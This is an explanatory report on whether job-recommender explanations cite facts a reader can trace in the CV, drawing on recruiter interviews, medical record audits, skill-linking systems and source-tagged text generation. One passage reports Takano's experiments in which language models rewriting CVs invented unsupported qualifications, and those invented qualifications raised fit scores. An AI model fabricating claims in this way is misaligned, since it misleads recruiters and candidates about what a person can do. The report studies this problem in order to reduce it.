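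If people do treat explanations as a source of facts, grounding becomes more important, because someone who ignores the model's weights will still believe an invented skill as readily as a real one. A recruiter who reads that the accounts assistant has three years of bookkeeping experience may disregard how much this counted in the ranking but still rely on it when choosing her. Recruiters who use the model as decision support can overrule its judgement, but they are still exposed to its factual errors.

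### A CV with the reasons marked on it

Schellingerhout and colleagues propose an interface to make the facts easier to check. It would show the CV or vacancy and highlight the items the explanation mentions, such as relevant work experience. People could select which items to consider, and the interface would ideally distinguish hard requirements, such as a minimum level of education, from soft ones.

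The proposal responds to several complaints. Participants distrusted explanations limited to three paths because something important might have been left out. Showing the whole document would let readers look beyond the selected facts without reading a crowded graph. The recruiters from 2023 would have the CV in front of them and would no longer need to search for the supporting line.

However, the interface can only highlight text that appears in the CV. If a skill such as bookkeeping is recorded only in the agency's database, the interface has to omit it or display it elsewhere, such as in a panel beside the CV labelled as information from the agency's records.

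Schellingerhout and colleagues also want to highlight a lack of proficiency in a skill, which raises a similar problem because people rarely write in a CV what they cannot do. The designer could highlight the requirement in the vacancy and state that the CV contains no match. Readers would need to understand that this means only that the system found no match, and that the candidate may still have the skill.

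The 2024 study did not build or test this interface. In the doctoral paper, Schellingerhout plans to connect every item of structured data to a word or phrase in the document, as a step towards it. Schellingerhout concedes that some items might still appear only in the data or only in the document.

Later publications have not yet reported the missing test. Schellingerhout and colleagues stated in their 2025 presentation of OKRA that candidates, recruiters and employers had not evaluated its explanations, and they planned a large user study. In February 2026, Polich described Schellingerhout as a fourth-year doctoral student who was still working on building graphs from CVs and vacancies and planned trials with real job seekers. The finished thesis does not appear to have been published.

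### How far interviews can go

Even a study as small as the 2024 one will probably reveal any moderately common problem, provided that the explanations shown to participants contain it. If one user in ten would be confused by a record-only item and mention it, the chance that at least one participant brings it up is 47% with six participants and 96% with 30.

These interviews are much worse at measuring how common the confusion is. If ten of the 30 participants had reported it, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 19% to 51%, even if they were a random sample of users. The sample was not random, because participants came from the researchers' networks and one large staffing company. More interviews would narrow the range only if the interviewers asked about this problem. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic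 Hiring* (2025) draws on 40 interviews with recruiters, other agency staff, job seekers and companies, but its subject is fairness. The recommender in that study also uses only the text of the CV and the job posting, so its users would be unlikely to see a skill that came from a separate record.

Thinking aloud catches confusion as it happens, before people forget it or tidy it up. If a recruiter stops and asks where a skill came from, that is good evidence that the explanation puzzled them. Silence is harder to interpret, because the recruiter may have found the skill in the CV or may never have looked. In the second round of the 2024 study, some participants said that they didn't need to read the explanations again, and anyone who skipped them could not have noticed an unsupported claim. Talking also takes time and can make people more deliberate, so 330 seconds is a poor estimate of how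 long a recruiter would spend at work.

Schellingerhout and colleagues asked participants what information was missing, what seemed not to make sense and what they would add. Participants could mention a mismatch in response, but they weren't asked to find each cited fact in the CV, so a count of spontaneous complaints would probably have been too low.

Participants can also describe a difficulty accurately but be wrong about the remedy. People who ask for exact phrases from the CV may trust an explanation more when it includes them, yet be no better at spotting a false claim. To test this, researchers could show everyone the same explanation but remove the line about bookkeeping from half of the CVs, then record who notices, how long each participant searches and whom they choose.

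## Audits: how often records, documents and explanations disagree

An audit takes facts from one source, such as a record, looks for each one in another, such as the matching document, and counts how many are missing. None of the interview studies did this. Most of the audits come from medicine, because hospitals and doctors keep both coded tables and free-text notes about the same patients.

### Hospital notes checked against database tables

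*EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared 105 notes with 13 tables from MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers labelled the data themselves, marking 4,101 entities in the notes, meaning facts they could look up in a table, such as "WBC 10.0" (a white blood cell count) or "Vancomycin was started". They left out looser statements such as "BP was stable", because a table could express them in several ways.

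For each entity, a search tool suggested matching table entries. It expanded abbreviations and replaced brand names with generic ones, such as "Tylenol" with "acetaminophen". The annotators then queried the database for the value, unit and time given in the note. If the query returned nothing, they dropped one condition at a time to find which detail caused the mismatch. Precise times had to match exactly, but for a phrase such as "shortly after discharge", the annotators accepted any time within a day before or after.

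An entity counted as inconsistent if even one detail differed. Most fact-checking datasets treat one source as the evidence and label claims as supported or refuted. Kwon and colleagues avoided those labels because either source could be wrong. A doctor may paste an outdated paragraph into a note, or someone may enter the wrong test result. An inconsistency therefore doesn't show which source to correct.

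The second audit, *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), produced a dataset called EHR-ReasonCon, which includes statements that need interpretation. To check "anemia on admission", for example, annotators looked at haemoglobin values from the day before admission to the day after. Eight annotators used eight search tools. One tool searched by meaning, so that "alert" led to the table entry for level of consciousness, and others retrieved rows by time or value. Two annotators labelled each note independently and settled their differences, and a reviewer then checked all 105 notes. When both annotators had marked the same entity, they gave it the same label 89% of the time, compared with 94% for a sample of EHRCon's notes.

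| Type of note | EHRCon: entities | EHRCon: inconsistent | EHR-ReasonCon: entities | EHR-ReasonCon: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries (38) | 1,908 | 727 (38%) | 3,497 | 1,456 (42%) |
| Physician notes (33) | 1,530 | 300 (20%) | 2,841 | 453 (16%) |
| Nursing notes (34) | 663 | 141 (21%) | 1,704 | 286 (17%) |
| All notes (105) | 4,101 | 1,168 (28%) | 8,042 | 2,195 (27%) |

The two audits almost certainly use the same 105 notes, because both datasets contain the same number of notes of each type, with the same average lengths. Their overall rates are nearly the same, but the second audit therefore doesn't independently confirm the first.

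Discharge summaries disagree with the tables about twice as often as the other notes. Kwon and colleagues suggest in the EHRCon paper that timing may be the reason. Discharge summaries sum up the main events and treatments at the end of a stay, whereas nurses and physicians write the other notes as events happen. Too narrow a search probably didn't cause the difference, because when a discharge summary gave no time for an event, the annotators accepted a match from any point in the stay, a looser rule than the one for the other notes.

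Many of the discrepancies are small. In EHRCon, 56% of them concerned time, and 58% of those were differences of one hour, possibly caused by the hospital's software. One-hour differences therefore make up about a third of all discrepancies. If that share applies to the 1,168 inconsistent entities, excluding one-hour differences would lower the overall rate from 28% to about 19%. The equivalent in recruitment would be a CV that gives March as the end of a job when the database has April, which wouldn't stop a recruiter from finding the job.

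In EHR-ReasonCon, a table held a conflicting detail in 51.3% of discrepancies, and the tables held no evidence in the other 48.7%. About 13% of the entities in the notes therefore had no counterpart in the tables. The paper also attributes 50.3% of inconsistencies to time and 30.5% to values. Those shares presumably refer only to the conflicting details, since they total 80.8% and the discrepancies with no evidence already account for 48.7%. If so, timing errors make up about a quarter of all discrepancies.

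The timing figures also need caution because MIMIC-III's curators shifted the dates in the notes to protect privacy. Kwon and colleagues warn that such preprocessing can create mismatches that were not in the hospital's original records.

For explanations that draw on a record, the larger limitation is that both audits start from the note and check it against the tables, as do their accompanying programs, CheckEHR and EHR-INSPECTOR. The recruiter has the opposite problem, because the database contains an entry that the CV doesn't mention. Suppose a patient's record lists 20 diagnoses and the note correctly mentions 12 of them. An audit that starts from the note would find no disagreement, although the other 8 diagnoses (40%) are record-only items.

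### From the record to the text

In *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) compared coded records with free-text notes in both directions for 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners. Of 132 million coded items, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and measurements, 42% had a similar item somewhere in the same patient's notes. Only 13% of the items that software extracted from the notes had a similar code. Because the two rates differ so much for the same patients, a rate measured from text to record cannot stand in for one measured from record to text.

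The 58% of coded items with no match is a poor guide to explanations, because the codes include many routine entries that a doctor has little reason to repeat in prose. Diagnoses and other conditions are closer to the facts an explanation would cite, and 25% of these had no match in the patient's notes.

There were too many notes for people to read, so the matching was automatic. Software extracted medical terms from the text, and a language model turned each term and each code into an embedding. Seinen and colleagues counted two items as a match if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65, on a scale from −1 to 1. To choose the cut-off, they judged 1,764 pairs by hand and looked for the value that best separated similar from dissimilar pairs. The best values in their four samples fell between 0.55 and 0.65, and they used the highest.

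The method can overcount or undercount record-only codes. If the software missed a diagnosis in the text, or the doctor used an unusual abbreviation, the code would wrongly appear to be record-only. Seinen and colleagues also excluded terms with a qualifier, such as a negation or a reference to the past, so "had pneumonia in 2019" may not have counted as a mention of pneumonia. The method can also miss record-only codes, because similarity is a looser test than entailment. Two related diagnoses can have similar embeddings even if neither implies the other, and a long file is more likely to contain such a match.

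Human reviewers have made the same kind of comparison on a smaller scale, to check government payments to health insurers. The US government pays private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more serious diagnoses. The Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checks whether patients' clinical documents support the diagnosis codes that insurers submit. Its audits of Humana, EmblemHealth, CarePlus and Cigna HealthSpring of Florida, all titled *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Diagnosis Codes*, each sampled 200 members who had at least one diagnosis that affected payment. The insurer supplied the documents, and independent medical reviewers decided whether they supported each payment category, a group of related diagnoses.

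| Insurer | Categories checked | Not supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna HealthSpring of Florida | 1,470 | 69 | 5% |
| Humana | 1,525 | 203 | 13% |
| CarePlus | 1,656 | 446 | 27% |
| EmblemHealth | 1,222 | 362 | 30% |

These are the most useful record-to-text figures, because trained people read the documents and the audits were not limited to codes already under suspicion. The share of codes without support was six times as high at EmblemHealth as at Cigna HealthSpring, so no single rate can safely be applied to a recruitment agency. The payment rules also affect the rates in two opposite ways. Insurers earn more by submitting extra diagnoses, which encourages unsupported codes and raises the rate. They also had a strong incentive to find the best supporting document for each code, which lowers it, whereas a recruiter has only the CV.

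Some unsupported categories were close to the truth. At CarePlus, the reviewers found a milder or more severe form of the same disease in 64 of the 446 cases. Similarly, a CV might show some bookkeeping experience but not three years of it. The reviewers also found 52 categories that CarePlus should have submitted but hadn't.

Audits of codes that HHS OIG had singled out as likely errors found much higher figures. HHS OIG's *Toolkit* reports that about 70% of such codes had no support in the documents. An HHS OIG audit of high-risk acute stroke codes found that the codes were unsupported for all 97 sampled members. According to *OIG audit finds unsupported stroke diagnoses may have led to millions*, an article from ACDIS, an association of clinical documentation specialists, the documents for four of the 97 were missing, and many of the others recorded a past stroke but not a current one.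 A search for the word "stroke" would have matched those documents, even though they did not entail the coded diagnosis.

For *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes*, reviewers manually checked the notes of 200 patients with a diagnosis code for a suicide attempt or intentional self-harm and 200 without one. For 39 of the coded patients, about one in five, the notes did not document the event. Only two of the patients without a code had a documented event. The reviewers read only notes from the 24 hours after the event, so later notes may have documented some of the 39 missing events.

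Codes and notes appear to disagree more often when less of the text is available. When Seinen and colleagues compared each code only with the notes from the same visit, the share of conditions with a match fell from 75% to 55%. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) describes a similar problem in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Hospital coders assigned the diagnosis codes after reading the full chart, but the public release contains only part of it, so many codes have no evidence in the released text. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020), software that searched the diagnosis section of discharge summaries also missed many assigned codes. According to the paper, some of these codes probably came from elsewhere in the admission, and others may be mistakes.

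The same skill can therefore be a record-only item for one reader and not for another. For example, a consultant at the agency might find bookkeeping mentioned in the notes of a phone call with the candidate, but the client would not see it because they receive only the CV.

These measured rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier example of an explanation that cites three items. If items are missing independently, about 13% of explanations would contain at least one unsupported item at Cigna HealthSpring's rate of 5%, 58% at the 25% that Seinen and colleagues found for conditions, and 65% at EmblemHealth's 30%.

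### The missing count for CVs

None of the recruitment studies described so far counted how many entries in an agency's database were missing from the same candidates' CVs. The data for OKRA contained both database entries and CVs, but Schellingerhout and colleagues used them to measure ranking quality. *Better Together* compared the skills on CVs with interview performance, which tests whether a CV is true rather than complete.

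The rate may be higher in recruitment than in medicine, because candidates write CVs to persuade, often in one or two pages, and leave out whatever doesn't help, while doctors write notes partly so that a colleague can take over. But nearly all entries that software extracted from a CV should have a source in its text, so the rate probably depends most on how many entries came from interviews and forms.

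An agency could find out fairly cheaply by drawing 200 candidates at random, listing the ten or so skills in each record, and having two people look for every skill in the CV. They would mark each one as stated, implied by other text, or absent. With 30% of the 2,000 skills absent, the margin of error would be about two percentage points if each skill were independent of the others, and about six points in the worst case, where each candidate's skills were all present or all absent. The agency would then have to ask the candidates which of the absent skills they actually have.

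The agency should also count the skills that its explanations cite. A database could contain many record-only items that the recommender never mentions, or only a few that appear constantly because they decide the rankings.

### Explanations checked claim by claim

The audits so far compared two sources with each other. Kabongo and Guigue (2025) audited generated explanations instead, in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*. They tested six systems that recommend products and write a reason for each suggestion, using Amazon reviews from five categories: toys, clothing, beauty, sports and mobile phones. The systems ranged from older recurrent networks to XRec, which uses the language model Llama 2.

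To build a list of facts to check against, they first chose ten topics for each category, such as fit or material for clothing. They then used a language model to extract short statements on those topics from every review and mark each as positive, negative or neutral. From a sweater review, for example, it would keep the statements that the material feels cheap, the size is accurate and the design is cute, but drop the remark that the sweater was a gift for the reviewer's sister. They used simple rules to join the statements into a reference explanation, which averaged about five statements.

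Kabongo and Guigue then split each generated explanation into claims and had a second language model score how well the reference supported each one. Precision is the average of these scores. If a generated explanation makes n claims, c₁ to cₙ, and s(c, R) is the support that the reference R gives to claim c, then

precision = [s(c₁, R) + … + s(cₙ, R)] / n

Recall instead scores how well the generated explanation supports each statement in the reference. If a system makes four claims about the sweater and the reference fully supports one of them, precision is 25%. If that claim covers one of the three statements in the reference, recall is 33%.

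Both scores were low for every system and product category. Average precision ranged from 4% for the weakest system on toys to 33% for XRec on sports equipment, and average recall ranged from 0.3% to 30%. The same systems scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure that compares the embeddings of the words in two texts and on which identical texts score 1.

The gap between 0.33 and 0.90 somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because BERTScore tends to score any two fluent texts on the same subject highly. "The material feels cheap" and "the material feels soft" differ by only one word, but that word would matter to a buyer. The rankings are better evidence that text similarity is a poor guide to factual support. XRec was among the worst systems on the similarity measures but had the highest precision in four of the five categories.

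However, XRec's lead depends on the method of checking. Kabongo and Guigue also used a smaller model trained to recognise entailment, which compared each generated claim with one reference statement at a time and kept the best result. By that measure, XRec had the lowest precision in the same four categories, and its precision on sports equipment fell from 33% to 10%. Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to how much text each method considers, since the language model was given the whole reference at once. They prefer the language model's scores, which were more stable. But they acknowledge that the extraction step can make mistakes, and they report no systematic comparison of either method with human judgements. The audit is therefore good evidence that support was low, but it doesn't reliably show which system was best.

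Precision here resembles groundedness, because both measure the share of claims that a text supports. The important difference is that a candidate's CV exists before the recommendation and the system can read it, whereas these systems couldn't see the review that supplied the reference. They had to predict what a customer would later say about a product from that customer's other reviews and other people's reviews of the product.

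An unsupported claim about a product may therefore be true. If a system praises the sweater's warmth, and the customer agrees but writes only about the design, the claim counts against precision. The same happens in recruitment when a CV omits a real skill. But whether a candidate has done bookkeeping is a matter of fact, while reviews mostly contain opinions, so two customers can disagree about a sweater without either being wrong.

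Recall transfers less well from product explanations to recruitment. A product explanation would ideally cover everything a customer cared about, but an explanation for a recruiter should leave out most of the CV, such as a summer job in a bakery when the post is in accounts. Recall would be useful only if measured against a shorter list, such as the CV facts relevant to the vacancy's requirements.

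The 33% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a job recommender would cite something missing from a CV. A system that is given the CV should do this much less often. An agency could still usefully copy the procedure by splitting its explanations into claims and checking each one against both the CV and the database. It could then count claims supported only by the database separately from claims that neither source supports.

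### Which disagreements matter to a reader

All these audits give every disagreement the same weight. In EHRCon, a blood test entered an hour late counts as one inconsistency, and so does a drug the patient never received. A reader would probably never notice the first, while the second could lead to a dangerous prescription. An agency that cut its rate of missing items from 30% to 10% might still be missing the most important ones, such as the licences and qualifications that clients rely on.

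A count of mismatches also doesn't measure how people respond to them. If 58% of explanations cite something missing from the CV, but recruiters check only one explanation in ten, they would find a mismatch in about 6% of all explanations, assuming they check at random and always spot the problem. They might then phone the candidate, reject her or ignore the discrepancy. The other mismatches would go unnoticed, and any harm would depend on how many of the missing skills the candidates actually had. To measure how people respond, researchers have to show them explanations with known errors and observe what they decide.

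## Reports on built systems: linking records to passages

Linking means matching an item in a record to the passage of the document that states it. Before writing an explanation, an agency's software can look for each recorded skill in the CV and keep the passages it finds. The agency then learns which recorded skills the CV lacks without waiting for an audit. Schellingerhout proposed linking in 2024 as a remedy for the confusion in the mock-up study, and several developers have built systems that do part of it.

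### From a skill in the table to a line in the CV

Suppose the record lists bookkeeping and the CV has the line "kept the purchase and sales ledgers for a furniture wholesaler". The software extracts phrases from the CV, including the one about ledgers, and notes where each begins and ends. It then maps both the phrase and the record's label to concepts in a shared vocabulary, such as ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations. If both map to the same concept, the software stores the passage alongside the record's entry. It marks any remaining entry as having no match.

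*GraphRAGProv* (2026) describes a method for tracing answers back to their sources. A language model turns each paragraph into triples and quotes the paragraph to support the parts of each triple. An ordinary program then searches for each quotation and records its exact position. If the program can't find a quotation, it prompts the model for a correction, and it never treats a quotation it can't locate as exact evidence. When two passages yield the same triple, each keeps its own identifier, so a recruiter could open both places where a CV mentions bookkeeping. The search proves that the quoted words are in the CV, but not that they support the claim.

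Matching a record to the right passage is harder than storing the link between them. For example, a CV might have three lines related to bookkeeping, one about ledgers, one that says "sold bookkeeping software to small firms", and one that says "worked in a hospital's finance department". Only the line about ledgers supports a claim that the person has done bookkeeping.

Exact matching looks for the same word, so it passes over the ledgers and accepts the software sales.

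Embedding similarity compares texts as vectors, so it can connect a line about ledgers with bookkeeping even though they share no words. But a line about selling bookkeeping software is also close to bookkeeping in subject. If that line scores higher than the one about ledgers, no cut-off can accept the right line and reject the wrong one. *Entity Linking in the Job Market Domain* (Zhang, van der Goot and Plank, 2024) reports a real case from job advertisements, in which one model linked "You can ride a bike" to the skill "sell bicycles" and the other linked it to "drive two-wheeled vehicles".

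A large language model can usually tell selling software from keeping books, and is more likely to err by inferring too much. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of how well models judge seniority from CVs, notes that a model such as GPT-4 can reveal skills that a CV implies but doesn't list. This helps recruiters find overlooked candidates, but it can also produce bad links. The model might infer bookkeeping from the hospital job and send the recruiter to a line that doesn't mention bookkeeping.

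The methods tend to fail on different lines, so it makes sense to combine them. *From Lexical Baselines to Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that, for this reason, gives an AI agent word search and embedding search as separate tools.

### How accurate the links are

In *Enhancing Job Matching*, Saroglou, Diamantaras and colleagues (2025) linked job advertisements to ESCO's 13,896 skills. Embedding whole sentences and taking the nearest skill gave a correct match for 22% of sentences. Extracting the skill phrases first and embedding only those raised the figure to 40%. In one advertisement for someone with strong Java skills, the whole-sentence method returned "recruit employees", probably because the sentence opened by announcing a vacancy. The phrase method returned Java and web programming. However, extraction can also discard important context. For a "subject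 specialist" who would teach secondary school students, the phrase method returned securities analyst, while using the whole text returned secondary school teacher.

The 40% figure leaves out the hardest cases. Before scoring, Saroglou and colleagues removed the 981 skill mentions, out of 2,406 in the test data, that had no ESCO skill to link to. Zhang and colleagues, whose test data came from the same source, explain that such mentions are either too vague or missing from ESCO.

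Saroglou and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and Gemini for the ESCO entry directly, and the models often invented codes and labels. Those models are now old, and a program can easily reject a code that isn't in ESCO. One of Zhang and colleagues' models can generate only ESCO titles, so it avoids the problem.

An agency's task is easier than these tests because its software only has to decide whether a CV supports each of ten known skills, not pick one concept out of nearly 14,000. The scoring was also strict. For the phrase "develop your team", a model got no credit for "shape organisational teams based on competencies" because the official answer was "manage a team". An agency would have to test a linker on its own CVs to learn how often recruiters would see a wrong link.

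### Joining the text to the record

Schellingerhout's doctoral paper describes two plans for linking records to text in a job recommender. In the first, software builds a graph from the text of the CV and joins it to the graph from the record, so that the bookkeeping node leads to a phrase in the CV. Schellingerhout expects this to require training data, because without it the model's output would probably fit poorly into the agency's existing categories. In the second, software clusters the embeddings of similar terms and treats each cluster as one concept. Clustering needs no training examples, but Schellingerhout expects it to be less reliable and to leave mismatches.

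Clustering also treats support as symmetric. If bookkeeping and chartered accountancy are in the same cluster, a bookkeeper's CV will appear to support the claim that she is a chartered accountant.

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on more than 120,000 examples written by a language model, then tested them on real job advertisements. Trained only on those examples, their better model ranked the right skill first for 12.8% of mentions. A version trained only to link text to Wikipedia reached 23.3%, and training on both gave 23.6%. The Wikipedia training therefore helped much more than the artificial examples did, which suggests that an agency short of training data could start from a general linker and save its own labelled CVs for testing.

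### Graphs built only from text

A developer can skip the joining step by building the whole graph from documents. Every node then comes from text in a CV or a vacancy, so in principle the graph has no items found only in the record. But it also leaves out any information that only the record holds, and the results Schellingerhout and colleagues reported for OKRA suggest that this loss can be large.

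*HRGraph* (Wasi, 2024), an early example, built graphs from 200 CVs and 200 job descriptions in 20 fields of work. Google's Gemini model extracted the skills, education and experience, and the system recommended jobs by ranking those within three steps of the candidate's items in the graph. With five recommendations per person, accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.670 for using the extracted items directly and 0.323 for random recommendations.

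The instructions limited each item to one or two words, so "basic bookkeeping", "ten years of bookkeeping" and "no bookkeeping experience" could all become the same node. HRGraph doesn't store the passage, so a reader has to search the CV for "bookkeeping" to find out which phrase it contained.

In one of Wasi's cases, the system recommended an accountant's job to a salesperson because "accounting" was among the items that the CV shared with the job descriptions. Wasi presents this as a nuanced explanation that could help someone who wants to change careers, and perhaps it would. But a salesperson's CV can mention accounting as a skill, a university course or an industry that the person sold to, and the node is the same in each case.

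Extraction can also create items that don't appear in the text. Wasi's prompt asked for "any other helpful token that is important for a job", which leaves room for guesswork, and Wasi acknowledges that the model sometimes strayed from its instructions. Wasi evaluated the recommendations but not the extraction, so the number of false nodes is unknown. For a recruiter, a false node is worse than most record-only items because no CV, interview or form supports it.

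*Human-Centric AI*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (Dijkhuizen, 2025), addressed part of this problem. A language model builds a graph from CVs and job descriptions, and Dijkhuizen measured how well it extracted the information. The step that writes the explanation receives both the graph and text from the CV, so the model can quote the line that supports an item, which would let a reader trace it, but the model won't necessarily do so.

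Dijkhuizen also interviewed HR professionals, who preferred short explanations that opened with a summary. They found overviews of the whole candidate pool more useful than dense pictures of individual candidates. Short summaries leave little room for passages, so a design that suits these readers would probably put each passage behind a link.

### Explanations written from graph evidence

*JobMatchAI* also extracts a graph from the CV. Its writing model receives only the graph paths and six scores, for factors such as skills, experience and location. The developers audited 95 explanations for 16 users and found no unsupported claims. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of explanations containing such claims, or more if explanations for the same user tend to share errors. The developers also seem to have checked claims against the scores and the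 graph, in which case a skill that the software had wrongly extracted from a CV would have counted as supported.

Such errors do occur. On 45 labelled CVs, 94% of the skills that the software extracted were correct. At that rate, if errors are independent, 17% of explanations that cite three extracted skills would include at least one false one (1 − 0.94³). The software also found only 12% of the skills in the CVs. The developers accepted missing so many because a false skill would spread through the graph and distort the ranking. A missed skill is the reverse of a record-only item, since it is in the CV but not in the graph, and the explanation may list it as a weakness.

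The graph also links related skills, so a candidate who lists Kubernetes, a tool for managing packaged software, can match a job that asks for "container orchestration". The explanation may then use a term that isn't in the CV. The developers' sample explanation praises a candidate's "verified expertise in Python and React". Their paper calls a skill match verified when the graph connects both the candidate and the job to that skill, which doesn't mean anyone has tested the candidate.

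*LANTERN* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn shows explanations to job seekers. Members see a high, medium or low rating beside a vacancy and can ask for the reasons. The explanation then compares each requirement in turn with the member's profile. This format makes checking easier, because readers know which requirement to look up and already know their own careers.

However, the explanation model reads the vacancy only as a list of requirements. Another model extracts this list to save computing, cutting the text by about 80%. Its extraction guidelines allow it to infer qualifications from keywords and expand short phrases into full statements. An explanation can therefore cite a requirement that isn't in the vacancy, and Fu and colleagues describe no pointers back to the original passages. A separate model produces the rating, so even a grounded explanation may not give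 the real reason for the rating.

Fu and colleagues scored the explanations mainly with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference. The references came from a larger "teacher" model that the small one had learned to imitate, so copying an unsupported claim from the teacher would raise the score. Human evaluators checked for hallucinations and judged the small model to be about as good as a proprietary teacher model, but the paper doesn't report a hallucination rate.

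*Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) describes the system that tracks sources most thoroughly. The system writes CVs and keeps a "vault" of a candidate's old CVs and structured career records. For each vacancy, it retrieves relevant passages and labels each with its source document. If it finds too little, a language model or a template supplies the text, but the system never places that text under a real employer's name.

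Abhinav tested the system on nine vacancies, using one candidate's history. For a senior data analyst post, the candidate's score on Abhinav's own measure of fit rose from 59 to 82 because the vault contained decade-old experience that the current CV left out. In effect, the system moved items found only in the record into the document, where a recruiter can read them. For two posts in genomics and neuroscience, where the candidate had no background, the vault supplied superficially similar material and the score fell by 8 points.

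The retrieval rule makes it easy to miss a passage in different words. It computes

confidence = 0.6 × similarity of meaning + 0.4 × overlap of wording

and discards anything below 0.75. Even a passage with a perfect score for meaning needs an overlap of at least 0.375 to survive, and "kept the purchase and sales ledgers" might not reach that for a vacancy that asks for bookkeeping.

The vault also keeps text that the system generated earlier, for reuse. If this text lost its label, the system could later retrieve text written by a model as evidence of what the candidate had done. The finished CV doesn't show the labels, so a recruiter can't trace its items back to their sources. Abhinav did not measure whether the labels were correct.

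### Four ways to treat an unmatched skill

Whichever linker an agency uses, some entries will have no match. In the earlier record, seven of the ten skills are in the CV. Suppose, using invented rates, that the linker finds 90% of those seven and wrongly matches 5% of the three that are absent. On average, it matches 6.3 skills correctly and 0.15 wrongly, and leaves 3.55 unmatched, including 0.7 that are in the CV.

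Omitting unmatched skills from the explanation takes the least effort. It reduces the share of available skills that the CV lacks from 30% to 0.15/6.45, or about 2%. The chance that an explanation with three randomly chosen skills cites at least one absent skill falls from 71% to about 6%. However, the agency can no longer cite, on average, 0.7 genuine skills per candidate as reasons.

Those results depend on a good linker. If the linker found only 12% of the skills in the CV, as JobMatchAI's extractor did, and still wrongly matched 5% of the absent ones, it would keep an average of 0.84 genuine skills and 0.15 absent ones per explanation. Absent skills would make up 15% of those kept, and most explanations would have almost nothing to cite.

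Omission does not change the ranking. Its main drawback is a loss of honesty, because it favours groundedness over faithfulness when the two conflict, without telling the reader.

The designer could instead show the skill with a label such as "from the agency's profile; not found in the CV". *Developing an Intelligent Job Recommendation System Using Semantic Retrieval and Explainable AI* (2026) describes a recommender that similarly lists matches in structured fields, such as industry or seniority, separately from words that the user's search shares with the job posting.

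A label keeps the real reason visible without changing the ranking. It also makes the linker's misses fairly harmless, since they only cause 0.7 skills per candidate to be labelled as missing from a CV that contains them. But the recruiter can't tell from a label whether the entry is true, and a fifteen-year-old entry can look as official as one from last week. Adding the entry's date and origin, such as an interview or a form, would help, though the recruiter would still have to decide whether to phone the candidate.

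Removing unmatched skills from the model's input avoids the conflict. This is the most honest treatment that needs no extra work from people, but it probably reduces accuracy the most. The model loses 3.55 of the ten skills, including 0.7 that the CV supports, and candidates with short CVs lose the most. The linker's mistakes affect who gets onto the shortlist as well as what the recruiter reads. The agency must also run the linker on every candidate it ranks, even those whose explanations nobody will open.

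Of these treatments, only asking the candidate, who can then update her CV, can separate true entries from false ones. At the invented rates, 200 candidates would have to answer about 710 questions in total, a fifth of them about skills already in their CVs. Some candidates won't reply before the post is filled, and some may confirm a skill they lack to get an interview.

In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, Takano (2026) had a language model rewrite ten invented CVs to suit particular vacancies. With ordinary instructions, 58 of 60 rewritten CVs contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was nearly seven per CV. Strict instructions against additions cut the average to about one, but half of the CVs still contained an unsupported claim. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, made unsupported claims in 18 of 20 CVs with the ordinary instructions.

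Takano then corrected a separate set of 60 by hand, using a checklist and a full list of each candidate's true claims. The review removed all six invented identities, such as made-up names, but only 133 of the 244 plausible claims that had been newly invented.

Answering one question about bookkeeping is much easier than checking a whole page for errors. Takano's results therefore support asking about one skill at a time and letting the candidate write the new line. Having a model rewrite the CV and asking the candidate to approve it would risk the mistakes that Takano's review missed.

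Labelling looks like the best default for most agencies because it hides nothing and takes little effort. Asking the candidate is worth the trouble when a place on the shortlist depends on an unmatched skill.

### What developers measure

Developers are well placed to describe how their systems work, and LinkedIn's account is good evidence that line-by-line explanations can run at scale. Developers also have little reason to exaggerate faults, so their reports of them are fairly credible, which makes JobMatchAI's 12% figure and Abhinav's two drops in score useful.

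These reports are a weaker guide to how often the systems work. Developers choose the cases, the measures and often the judges. Six of Abhinav's nine vacancies were in occupations where the candidate had already worked. Fu and colleagues keep their actual prompts and the absolute accuracy of their rating model confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

The usual measures of success also have little to do with tracing. Members' job application rate rose by 0.24% after LinkedIn introduced its system, but people may apply because of a claim they never checked. Scores for fit can even rise when a system invents facts. In Takano's experiment, CVs rewritten with ordinary instructions scored 4.88 out of 5 for fit with the vacancy, against 4.55 for those written under strict instructions. Takano attributes the advantage partly to invented qualifications that matched the job.

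An independent auditor could count the items a reader can trace, but would need the CVs and vacancies, which companies rarely release.

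## Controlled experiments: writing text that carries its sources

Once a linker has matched the record to the CV, the explanation still has to preserve those matches. If a language model writes "three years of bookkeeping" in ordinary prose, the text doesn't show where the number came from. Researchers have therefore tried making the model include its sources in the sentence. They give the same model the same data and change only how it writes, so they can attribute differences in the text to the writing method.

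### Placeholders for facts

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called symbolically grounded generation, or SymGen. The model receives the record in a format that gives every value a named field. It writes a placeholder with the field's name wherever it would normally copy a value into its sentence. An ordinary program then replaces each placeholder with the value and keeps a link from the inserted text to the field.

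For the accounts assistant, the model might write:

`The candidate has {{ candidate.bookkeeping.years }} years of {{ candidate.bookkeeping.label }}, and the post requires {{ vacancy.bookkeeping.years }}.`

The recruiter would read "The candidate has 3 years of bookkeeping, and the post requires 2." Three parts of that sentence carry links:

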